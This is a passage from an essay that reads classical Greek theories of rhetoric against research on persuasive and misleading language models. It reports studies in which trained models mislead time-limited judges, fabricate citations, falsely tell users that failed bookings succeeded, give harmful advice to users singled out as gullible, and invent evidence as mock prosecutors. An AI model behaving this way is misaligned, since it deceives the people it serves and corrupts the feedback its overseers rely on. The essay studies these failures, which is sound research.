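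In section 11 of the Encomium of Helen, Gorgias argues that speech would have less power if everyone remembered the past, understood the present and foresaw the future. Because these are hard to do, most people rely on opinion on most subjects, and opinion is unreliable. His examples in section 13 extend beyond ignorant crowds to astronomers, who replace one opinion with another about obscure things, and philosophers, whose quick exchanges show how easily a belief can change.

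On this account, Socrates' limit hardly restricts the speaker. Socrates contrasts the ignorant crowd with the doctor who knows, but Gorgias thinks nearly everyone is ignorant of most of the facts that matter in a lawsuit or a debate. The jurors did not see the crime, and nobody in the Assembly knows how the war will end. A doctor who hears a speech about the war has to rely on opinion like everybody else. Plato partly agrees. In the *Phaedrus* (263a–b), Socrates points out that everyone understands the same thing by "iron" or "silver" but people disagree about "justice" and "goodness", and that rhetoric has more power over the disputed words.

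The *Encomium* is limited evidence, because Gorgias calls it a diversion for himself in its last line. He also says that everyone who persuades does so by moulding a false argument, which would include Gorgias himself. The comparison of persuasion to force goes too far. A juror who hears two opposed speeches can side with only one, so at least one speech must have failed to overpower him.

### Must a deceiver know the truth?

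In Plato's *Phaedrus*, young Phaedrus repeats the orators' claim that a speaker need not know what is really just, only what will seem just to the people who vote (260a). Socrates first answers with a story. Suppose Phaedrus thinks a horse is the tame animal with the longest ears, and Socrates, who knows no more about horses than he does, praises the donkey as a horse and urges him to ride one to war. An orator who praises evil to a city as good does the same thing, with worse results. The story shows that a speaker who doesn't know the subject can do harm, but it doesn't show that he will fail to persuade.

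So Socrates needs another argument, which he puts to Phaedrus as a series of questions (261e–262b):

1. It is easier to deceive people about things that differ a little than about things that differ a lot.
2. A speaker who moves from a thing to its opposite by small steps is less likely to be caught than one who takes large steps.
3. So anyone who means to deceive others, and not be deceived himself, must know exactly how things resemble each other and how they differ.
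4. Nobody who is ignorant of the truth about a thing can judge how closely other things resemble it.
5. People who hold false beliefs came to them through resemblances.
6. So a speaker who doesn't know what each thing really is cannot lead people by small steps from the truth to its opposite, or avoid it when someone does this to him.

For example, a speaker might want to pass off a loan as a gift. He starts with an interest-free loan, moves to one with no repayment date, then to one the lender has stopped asking about, and finally to a gift. Plato claims that only someone who understands what loans and gifts are could plan these steps.

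The argument depends on the third step, and *Deception and Knowledge in the Phaedrus* (Moore, 2013) shows that this step doesn't follow from the first two. Until then, Phaedrus can take a "small step" to be any step that the audience will accept as small. Step 3 replaces this with real resemblances between things, and nothing before it justifies the change. To pass off the loan, a speaker has to know which of these arrangements his listener will treat as the same. If the listener has odd ideas about loans, the speaker needs to know those ideas, and a correct account of lending might lead him to choose the wrong steps. The donkey story already relies on this, because in it Socrates knows only what Phaedrus believes.

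Moore thinks Plato included the fallacy on purpose. On his reading, Socrates uses false resemblances to lead Phaedrus to the opposite of what he believed, so that Phaedrus can later notice how easily a tight argument fooled him. The text gives this some support, since Socrates hands the argument over to imaginary "noble creatures" and tells them to persuade Phaedrus (261a), which is not how he usually presents his own views. But Socrates uses the conclusion again later, against the rhetorician Tisias (273d), which would be strange if it were only a trap. Moore answers that Socrates distances himself from that speech too.

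Socrates makes a weaker claim to Tisias, which is easier to defend. He says that someone who knows the truth is always *best* able to find things that resemble it. Most people are roughly right about familiar things, so a speaker who knows the facts has a fair idea of what they will accept. Moore notes that to persuade a geometer about geometry, it may help to work through the geometry as she would. On this view, knowing the subject is useful to a persuader but not necessary. A speaker without that knowledge could get by with a good record of which steps earlier audiences had accepted.

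Plato also asks for a second kind of knowledge, which does not depend on step 3. Someone who has drugs that warm, chill or purge people is not a doctor unless he knows whom to give them to, when and how much (268a–c). Similarly, a real teacher of rhetoric would say whether the soul has one form or several, classify souls and speeches, and explain why a certain kind of speech persuades one kind of soul and not another (271a–b). His pupil must then recognise these kinds in the people in front of him, and learn when to speak and when to keep quiet (271d–272a). In *Reflexões sobre a retórica no Górgias e no Fedro de Platão*, Fernandes (2025) argues that the *Phaedrus* completes the *Gorgias* and does not retract it. That seems right on this point, since a speaker who could give those explanations would have the account of causes that the flatterer in the *Gorgias* lacks.

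### Seventy-seven thousand conversations

If Gorgias is right, better technique should make a chatbot more persuasive even if it learns nothing more about the subject, whereas Plato's view implies that knowledge of the subject and the listener should help.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models. The newest models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, are now out of date. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group who had no such chat. They also extracted 466,769 checkable claims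 from the conversations and used a model with web search to score each one for accuracy.

The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade, using a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the first, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's belief. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. The table shows the results alongside two other comparisons from the study, all in percentage points.

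| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, against no persuasion training | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, against no persuasion training | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Instructions to fabricate, against instructions to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

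Hackenburg and colleagues report that the two Llama models shifted people's opinions by 7.3 points without any persuasion training. The reward model made them almost a third more persuasive. With it, the smaller model, which can run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller, about 0.6 points, for models that a commercial developer had already trained.

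The small Llama fits Gorgias's view that a speaker can persuade without knowing the subject. It learned nothing new about housing or immigration. It drafted its usual kind of replies, and a model that was good at predicting listeners' reactions chose among them. This predictor served as the record of accepted steps that Plato's argument overlooks. The researchers had made it from GPT-4o, so it was not ignorant and may have drawn on GPT-4o's knowledge of British politics. But they had trained it only to predict changes of belief, and its choices made the claims slightly less accurate.

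Plato's example of the man with the drugs suggests why imitation might have failed. The successful conversations contained many effective moves, but a model that copies them doesn't necessarily learn when to use each one. The reward model, by contrast, scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far. The study did not test this explanation, though, and imitation did make the models more accurate.

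The effect of model size gives some support to Plato's milder claim, that knowledge helps. Among models with the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in the computing used for pretraining added 1.83 points of persuasion, and the larger models were also more accurate. But larger models write and reason better as well as knowing more, so the gain may not come from knowledge. All the models in the study were also trained on an enormous amount of text, so none knew as little about politics as Gorgias did about medicine. A direct test would vary what one model knows about a subject without changing its skill with words.

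### Facts and things that look like facts

The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Some told the model to tell stories, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective set, which told it to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight sets, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

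The claims were not always true, which weakens this apparent support for Plato. Overall, 81% counted as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the whole study. The most effective persuaders therefore made about three times as many true claims as the average model, and about seven times as many false ones.

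The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the large Llama to make information up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is weak evidence on its own, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also compared all the conditions in the study, and after they controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

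So listeners responded to claims that sounded like evidence, and there is no sign that they discounted the false ones. This fits Gorgias's account well. Few people remember last year's hospital waiting times or can foresee what a new tax will raise, so a precise figure persuades them whether or not it is correct. Plato makes a version of the same point when Socrates tells Tisias that the public accepts what is probable because it resembles the truth (273d). A chatbot talks to one person at a time and can answer questions, so the excuse about large crowds and short speeches no longer applies. But it still produced belief in Socrates' sense here, because someone who accepts 25 claims without being able to tell which 15 are accurate has not learned those 15.

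The link between facts and persuasion is less certain than the accuracy figures. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and instructions that make a model sound more factual may also make it sound more serious or confident. The link would also account for only about 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32 points, because the reward model added just 1.15 claims to each conversation, at 0.30 points per claim.

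The automated accuracy scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers, but that comparison used only 198 messages, all from one version of GPT-4o. Also, a political position is not true or false in the way that a claim about waiting times is, and someone can reach a sensible view on immigration through a false statistic. The study can therefore show that people heard false claims, but not that they ended up with worse opinions. The models also faced no rival speaker, whereas Gorgias boasted of beating a doctor in open competition. A contest in 2026 did set AI against expert human persuaders.

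### Knowing the listener

Plato's demand that a speaker know souls has little support in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three ways of fitting the argument to the person. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that came with personal details such as age, gender, education, party and ideology, and gave such details to the reward model. These methods added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points without personalization, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

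Instructions that resemble Plato's method also did poorly. The model persuaded people less when it was told to connect the position to the listener's core moral values, or to hear the listener out before arguing, than when it was simply told to be persuasive. On this evidence, the same large set of facts works on nearly everyone, although many people who worry about AI and elections expect the danger to come from messages tailored to each voter.

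A defender of the *Phaedrus* could reply that Plato wanted a theory of the soul that explains *why* a kind of person yields to a kind of speech, and the models were given a survey form with no such explanation. Even the models without personal details had several turns to see how the person wrote and what they objected to, so the experiment measures what personal details add to a conversation. They may add more in a single message, or when a model has been talking with someone for months.

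The reward model also shows that knowledge of listeners in general is useful, since it was trained only to predict their reactions. Moore says a deceiver needs a sense of what audiences accept, and the model's training provided this without Plato's sorting of souls into kinds.

### Moving people and pleasing them

The reward model in this study predicted how far a reply would move someone towards a position the researchers had chosen. Reward models in preference training predict approval instead, and usually nobody has told the chatbot what the rater should end up believing. The two goals can conflict. A flatterer who tells people they were right all along may earn high ratings, but a reward model trained on belief change would give that reply a low score because it leaves their beliefs unchanged. An argument that does change someone's mind may be unpleasant to read and earn low ratings.

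The loss of accuracy under the persuasion reward model therefore doesn't show that training on approval makes models less accurate. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is closer to ordinary practice. The two are thought to be the same size, but OpenAI post-trained them differently, and the newer one was much more persuasive and much less accurate. However, OpenAI has not published what it changed, and both versions were instructed to persuade in the experiment. Researchers have to study models that were not instructed to persuade to find out whether approval alone produces unintended sophistry, in which a model becomes more convincing without being right more often.

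## Does training on approval teach a model to mislead?

Preference training rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one if the rater approves of both. A model can therefore raise its score by making fewer mistakes, or by making mistakes that are harder to catch. It can learn to do either without being instructed to persuade. How much each raises the score depends on how well the rater can check the answers.

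### A worked illustration

This illustration uses invented numbers. A model finds the true answer to a question with probability *p*. If its answer is wrong, the rater catches the error with probability *q*. If its answer is right, the rater always approves. A model that bluffs, giving a confident answer whether or not it has found the truth, wins approval with probability

$$p + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The first term covers right answers, and the rest covers wrong answers that the rater misses. On a hard question with *p* = 0.3, bluffing wins approval 86% of the time if the rater catches one error in five (*q* = 0.2), but only 37% of the time if the rater catches nine in ten (*q* = 0.9).

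Instead of bluffing, a model can honestly answer "I don't know". Suppose its bluffs are right 30% of the time. If raters approve of "I don't know" half the time, bluffing earns more approval unless the rater catches more than about 71% of errors. If they approve of it only 20% of the time, bluffing earns more approval even from a rater who catches every error. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical argument rather than an experiment, holds that raters do mark down answers that admit uncertainty.

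Approval equals 1 − *q*(1 − *p*), where 1 − *p* is the model's error rate and *q* is the rater's catch rate. With the careless rater, a model that is right 10 percentage points more often gains 2 points of approval, while a model that gets 10 points more of its errors past the rater gains 7. With the careful rater, the gains are 9 and 7. Hiding errors raises approval more than avoiding them whenever the error rate is higher than the catch rate. The two improvements may not be equally easy, and on a question the model has no means of answering, it can only get better at hiding its errors.

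Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models on rewards like these, with a program as the judge. In one task, the model had to say whether some Python code was correct. "Buggy" earned a reward *r* only if the model also gave an input on which the code failed. "Correct" always earned a fixed reward *b*, because tests can't prove that code will never fail. The model could therefore bluff by calling faulty code correct and still earn *b*. If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *p* × *r* on average. No run where this average exceeded *b* ended in general bluffing. When the average was below *b*, runs collapsed into bluffing unless the model improved quickly enough at finding counterexamples.

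Raising the reward for honesty worked only up to a point. When honest attempts earned three times the break-even amount, two models called about half of the *correct* programs buggy. *TruthRL* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for "I don't know": penalising it led to more false answers, rewarding it led to needless refusals, and a neutral reward worked best. The judge in these experiments is a program with fixed behaviour, whereas a human judge's catch rate can fall as the model changes.

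### Timed judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval teaches a model to mislead. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward records whether an answer is correct, and the human reward records whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that person, and it is the only one that shapes the model. If training raises human approval but leaves correctness unchanged, they call the result "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry.

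The researchers used two tasks in which they could independently check whether the model's work was correct. In the reading task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its official tests, of which there were 34 on average.

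For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific model had learned from people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question, and the general model from votes in Chatbot Arena. Because they had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for code, they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This crude measure correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

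The 35 judges hired for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. All the judges earned more money for correct judgments, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

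| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed; *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. The last row gives the study's best-known figures, rises of 24.1 points in reading and 18.3 in programming. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. In the illustration's terms, *q* fell from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first column and from 0.70 to 0.52 in the last. After training with the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance.

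The judges used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazy. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, which means the result did not come from a few gullible people.

The judges' comments show how the model's answers changed. One question asked about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with a vague paragraph about publishers having more to invest. After training, it defended the same answer with long quotations and invented figures for the gain to the British economy. The judge agreed because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and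 more tangled logic, so judges gave up reading them and relied on tests. One such program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the official tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the official tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

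### The model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. When they re-ran the reading task with the general reward model, the training score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time before any preference training.

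They found a likely reason in the code. The training program cut each story to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. Neither the general nor the task-specific reward model was given the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The trained model could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify right answers, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

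Chandna and colleagues fixed the setup. They gave both models the full story, which was too long for Llama-2-7B, so they replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and they instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. The training score also rose, and the reward hacking (a rising score with falling accuracy) disappeared.

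Because several things had changed at once, the researchers ran another version with the newer model and the new instructions but the old cuts to the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that access to the story produced the gain. The reward hacking still did not return, so either the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop it, but the researchers did not find out which. Wen and colleagues call it sophistry if approval rises without a matching rise in correctness. That would include a model that keeps guessing at chance while arguing better and better, though the re-analysis would not count this as reward hacking.

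The re-analysis used no human judges, so it can't settle whether the repaired model still misleads people. It also covers only one of the three settings. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and the team had an academic budget. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, unreadable programs. They didn't run a corrected version, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of that result. The evidence for the 18.3-point rise in programming is therefore stronger than the evidence for the larger rise in reading.

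Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design. A reward model that isn't given the story, they argued, stands in for real people who don't have time to check long documents. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. The model also fooled human judges in ways the reward model could not have directly rewarded, for instance by writing programs that passed tests the judges invented on the spot. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts, even if the largest laboratories have the resources to avoid it, and that intention is a matter of degree.

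The reply is more convincing about the judge than about the speaker. Raters often do assess answers about documents they haven't read, and a reward model built from their choices would have the same limitation. But removing the story from the *trained model's* input doesn't imitate any weakness of raters. It keeps *p* near 0.5, so the model can improve only by arguing better. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing story.

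### Audiences that cannot check

The dispute narrows the finding but does not refute it. In the reading task, training on approval made the model misleading when the judge couldn't check the answer and the model couldn't find it. When both had access to the story, similar training made the model more accurate. Socrates told Gorgias that an ignorant speaker convinces only ignorant listeners. The experiments suggest that practising in front of such listeners is also a problem, because the speaker gets no reward for learning the subject.

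Many real audiences, like the reward model without the story, have limited means of checking an answer. Even the judges in the original study had only three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read. Similarly, an answer with sources looks equally well supported whether or not the sources exist, and looking them up takes time.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. When asked for citations, post-trained models fabricated far more, while the three original base models fabricated less. The difference between the two groups was 47.8 points. A scoring model given only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, rated the post-trained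 answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more.

These results are what one would expect if training on approval had taught the models to invent sources. But Naboulsi had also registered a more specific prediction in advance, that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and that prediction failed. Instruction-following could also explain the pattern, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply something that looks like a citation when asked for one. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the rate of fabrication changes with it.

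### Users who can be gamed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains on user feedback instead of hired raters' judgments. (Carroll also worked on the re-analysis, which accepts that training on user feedback can teach models to mislead and doubts only the evidence about hired raters.)

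The researchers simulated the users with other language models. A chatbot based on Llama-3-8B talked with them, and they rated its replies. Training then moved the chatbot towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, and the cycle repeated. In one setting, the chatbot had to make a booking with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error message. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was telling users their bookings had succeeded. It told one couple that their anniversary table at a rooftop restaurant was waiting, although the error message had included an instruction not to give false information.

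In another setting, users asked for support in something harmful and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. The trained model told a chef recovering from a heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was "a great idea". Few real users seem likely to reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to give them harmful advice and everyone else ordinary advice. It could tell them apart by notes on their character from earlier conversations. In one example, the model was given the same message from a man who had been shouting at his staff and his wife, but with different notes about him. When the notes described him as independent, the model advised him to look for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his family and staff were weak and that he should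 assert his dominance.

This looks more like Plato's art of matching speeches to souls (*Phaedrus* 271a–272a) than anything in the political persuasion experiments, where personal details added less than half a point. The difference is probably that the same facts persuaded nearly everyone in those experiments, whereas harmful flattery pleases a few users and repels the rest, so a model can win approval from both groups only by telling them apart. Williams and colleagues note that hired raters are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

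The safeguards did not work well. The researchers mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each training round. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. It told a man who wanted a film festival pass that subtitles can be tiring and suggested he try a shorter film first. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

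No real person took part in this study, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users exploitable. The notes on character also made those users easy to spot. In some follow-up tests with subtler cues, the model had slightly more trouble telling them apart. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) suggests a weaker effect. Feedback from users raised the deception rate from 26.9% to 30.5% when 10% of them were biased, and to 33.5% when half were. How far real users would push a model probably depends on how much weight a developer gives their votes, as OpenAI found when it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

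### Plato's two imitators

A model that reports a booking that doesn't exist has said something false, but it's less clear that it has lied. Plato draws a useful distinction at the end of the *Sophist*, where a visitor from Elea and Theaetetus try to define a sophist.

The visitor classes the sophist as an imitator, and says that some imitators know what they are imitating and others don't (267b). Anyone who mimics Theaetetus has to know him, but many people who have only opinions about justice, not knowledge, try hard to seem just in what they do and say (267c). The visitor then divides these ignorant imitators by sincerity (267e–268a). The simple imitator thinks he knows what he only has opinions about. The dissembling imitator has spent so long among arguments that he suspects and fears he doesn't know what he claims to know in front of others. The dissembler who makes long speeches to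 crowds is a popular orator, and the one who works in private, with short arguments that force people to contradict themselves, is the sophist (268b–c).

So Plato's sophist is bluffing. He suspects he doesn't know the truth but speaks as if he did, whereas a liar in the usual sense knows the truth and hides it. The sophist's bluff is like the confident answer that the model in the worked illustration gives to a hard question.

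The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a different kind of speaker, the bullshitter, in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). The bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose without caring whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. Plato's dissembler is troubled by his ignorance, but Frankfurt's bullshitter need not be.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems can neither lie nor carelessly talk nonsense, since both require inner states and motives, which only the companies deploying the systems have. That is a fair warning against blaming the systems instead of the companies. But the distinction between lying and careless nonsense doesn't depend on a model having feelings about the truth. Researchers can ask whether a model carries information that its answer is false, and whether that information affects its output.

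In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model read an equipment log and answered a yes-or-no question about it. It sometimes gave the false answer even though it had assigned the true one a higher probability, because models choose their words partly at random. A false answer alone therefore doesn't establish that the model rated it more probable, so researchers have to check the probabilities or look inside the model to find out.

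### Claims that ignore what the model has read

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied Frankfurt's idea to shopping chatbots from their earlier work on hindsight feedback. They compared these chatbots before and after training on immediate ratings. In each test, the customer wanted a certain feature, and the researchers varied what the chatbot's product data showed about the cheapest item. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature.

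| Product data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row shows the behavior of Plato's dissembler. The model had no information to go on. It usually acknowledged this before training, but afterwards it usually claimed to know. The behavior in the last row is closer to lying, since the data contradicted the claim.

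To measure indifference to truth, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to a statement as its belief. They then computed a Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is close to 0 if the model always claims what it believes or always claims the opposite, because in both cases its claims depend on its beliefs. It is close to 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, more than confused about it.

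The index can't always distinguish indifference from lying. A salesman who knows which televisions have 8K resolution but says they all do is lying about some of them. Because his claim never varies, it doesn't correlate with his beliefs, so the index would class him as indifferent. The trained chatbot was partly like him, but the data still had some influence on its answers. It said the feature was absent 26% of the time when the data showed it was absent, compared with 1% when the data showed it was present.

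Training also changed which misleading answers did the most damage. *Paltering* means misleading people with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's strong past returns while leaving out its high risk, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch it. Before training, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the scale of benefit to the shopper. After training, the loss was 0.89, well above that for unsupported claims. However, the researchers used a language model to label these answers, and people given the same task agreed with each other only slightly more than chance.

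### Does knowledge cure the fault?

Both of Plato's imitators lack knowledge, which suggests that a speaker who gained it would stop misleading people. Researchers can test this with a model by improving its ability to distinguish true claims from false ones while keeping the reward the same.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to act as prosecutor, using records of real trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and a larger model acted as juror and reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability over three speeches. This rewards changing the juror's belief rather than gaining its approval, but neither kind of reward depends on accuracy. When the juror began with a 10% probability of convicting,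 the prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six over 100 training steps.

To test whether the inventions were lies, the researchers asked the model whether each one was a true fact about the case. In the trial over a man killed in Hammersmith in 1804, during a scare about a ghost, one invention was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The model recognised some inventions as false and accepted others as true. It accepted more of them when asked in the middle of the prosecution than when asked separately. Versions from later in training were worse at recognising the same false claims. The model seems to resemble both Plato's simple imitator and his dissembling one, and to become more like the simple one with practice at persuasion.

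Wei and colleagues then trained the model to recognise fabricated evidence while it kept learning to persuade. Its detection became nearly perfect, but the number of misleading or coercive strategies it used per trial barely changed. Explaining the rules worked little better. Some models listed the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning, then used them in the speech that followed. Any initial effect of the instructions faded as training continued.

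Better knowledge had not changed the model's conduct, but when the model lost part of its reward for each forbidden strategy, the number it used fell by more than half. The penalty did not make it noticeably better at detecting fabrications. It reduced coercion more than distortion of facts, and it made the speeches less persuasive than they would otherwise have become. The evidence comes from small models, and a single larger model served as both the juror and the auditor that counted the offences. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ignorance caused the conduct.

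Other results separate what a model represents from what it asserts. Bottman and Oblomkov gave models logic puzzles as well as code. Before training, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that reads the true answer from the model's internal activity. After one model had collapsed into bluffing, the probe could still read the true answer. More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent misleading answers. When Liang and colleagues had several models think step by step before answering, the models produced more empty rhetoric and paltering.

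Internal signs of the truth are not always easy to find, however. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had worked almost perfectly on another group's model, which had been deliberately trained to write faulty code on cue. On Wen and colleagues' own model, the detector did little better than chance. Their model may have had no usable internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the detector may have looked for the wrong sign. Developers can't assume that a method for detecting deliberately trained deception will also detect deception that nobody intended to train.

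Whether a model misleads may depend more on what it believes its judge wants than on what it knows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers made some copies of a model believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the organisation's leaders demanded honesty, and made other copies believe the reverse. Early in training, the difference in belief hardly affected whether the model broke an explicit promise or falsified a log. Later it had a large effect, and copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke the promise only 9% of the time.

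## Is the truth easier to argue for than falsehood?

Aristotle thought an honest speaker starts with an advantage, because truth and justice are by nature stronger than their opposites. If he was right, developers may have a remedy for models that mislead people despite having the right answer internally. They could have two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge, and the model defending the truth would usually win. Researchers have tried this since 2018, and the results depend heavily on what the judge can check.

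### What Aristotle claimed

Aristotle gives two reasons for his confidence. First, people have enough natural instinct for the truth and usually reach it (*Rhetoric* 1355a15–17). Second, a skilled speaker can argue either side of a question, but the facts don't support both sides equally well, and what is true is "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in" (1355a37–38). For example, a man who has repaid a loan can name the day, the place and the friend who watched, while a man who hasn't must invent these details and hope that the friend supports his story.

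Aristotle still wants speakers to practise arguing both sides, so that they can see clearly how things stand and answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He does not want them to argue both sides in earnest, because nobody should persuade people of what is wrong (1355a29–33).

Aristotle's claim is hard to test in a law court. Whenever the side telling the truth loses, he can reply that its advocate argued badly, and real advocates are never equally good. A fair test needs two equally able speakers, one on each side, and a known answer to check the verdict against.

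Aristotle also says that some people can't be taught, so even exact knowledge won't convince them, and a speaker has to start from what they already believe (1355a24–29). Listeners in general can't take in a complicated argument at a glance or follow a long chain of reasoning (1357a3–4). He thinks speakers ought to argue a case on the facts alone, but that delivery and style have a large effect because of the hearers' defects (1404a5–8). He adds that nobody uses fine language to teach geometry (1404a12). The advantage of truth therefore depends on whether the judge can follow enough of the proof.

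### Short arguments, real and apparent

Aristotle would fit a proof to such listeners by using an enthymeme, a deduction with few premises, often fewer than a complete one would need. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown as its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic Games (1357a19–21). The listeners supply the missing premise themselves, because everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown.

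The danger is that listeners won't check a step the speaker leaves unstated. Many enthymemes rely on signs, and Aristotle separates signs that prove something from signs that only suggest it (1357b). A fever proves that a man is ill, but fast breathing only suggests that he has a fever, because people also breathe fast for other reasons.

In *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle catalogues arguments that trade on such gaps. A real refutation takes what the opponent has granted and deduces from it the contradiction of what he maintains. An apparent refutation looks the same, as tin can look like silver (164b20–25), but the conclusion doesn't follow. One of his examples (167b8–12) comes from the courts. Suppose that a defendant denies being an adulterer, and the prosecutor gets him to grant two things:

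1. Adulterers dress up and wander about at night.
2. The defendant dresses up and wanders about at night.
3. So the defendant is an adulterer.

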